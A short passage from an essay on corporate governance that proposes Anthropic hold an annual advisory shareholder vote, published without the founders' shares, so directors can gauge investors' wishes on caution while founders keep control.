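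A stronger vote could do harm if it let investors remove directors, because they could then force a company to speed up. An advisory vote only lets them complain, and founders who believe a delay is right can ignore it. Anthropic could therefore go further at little risk by holding an advisory vote every year and publishing the result excluding the founders' shares. Its directors would learn whether the other owners wanted more caution or less, and the founders would keep the final decision.
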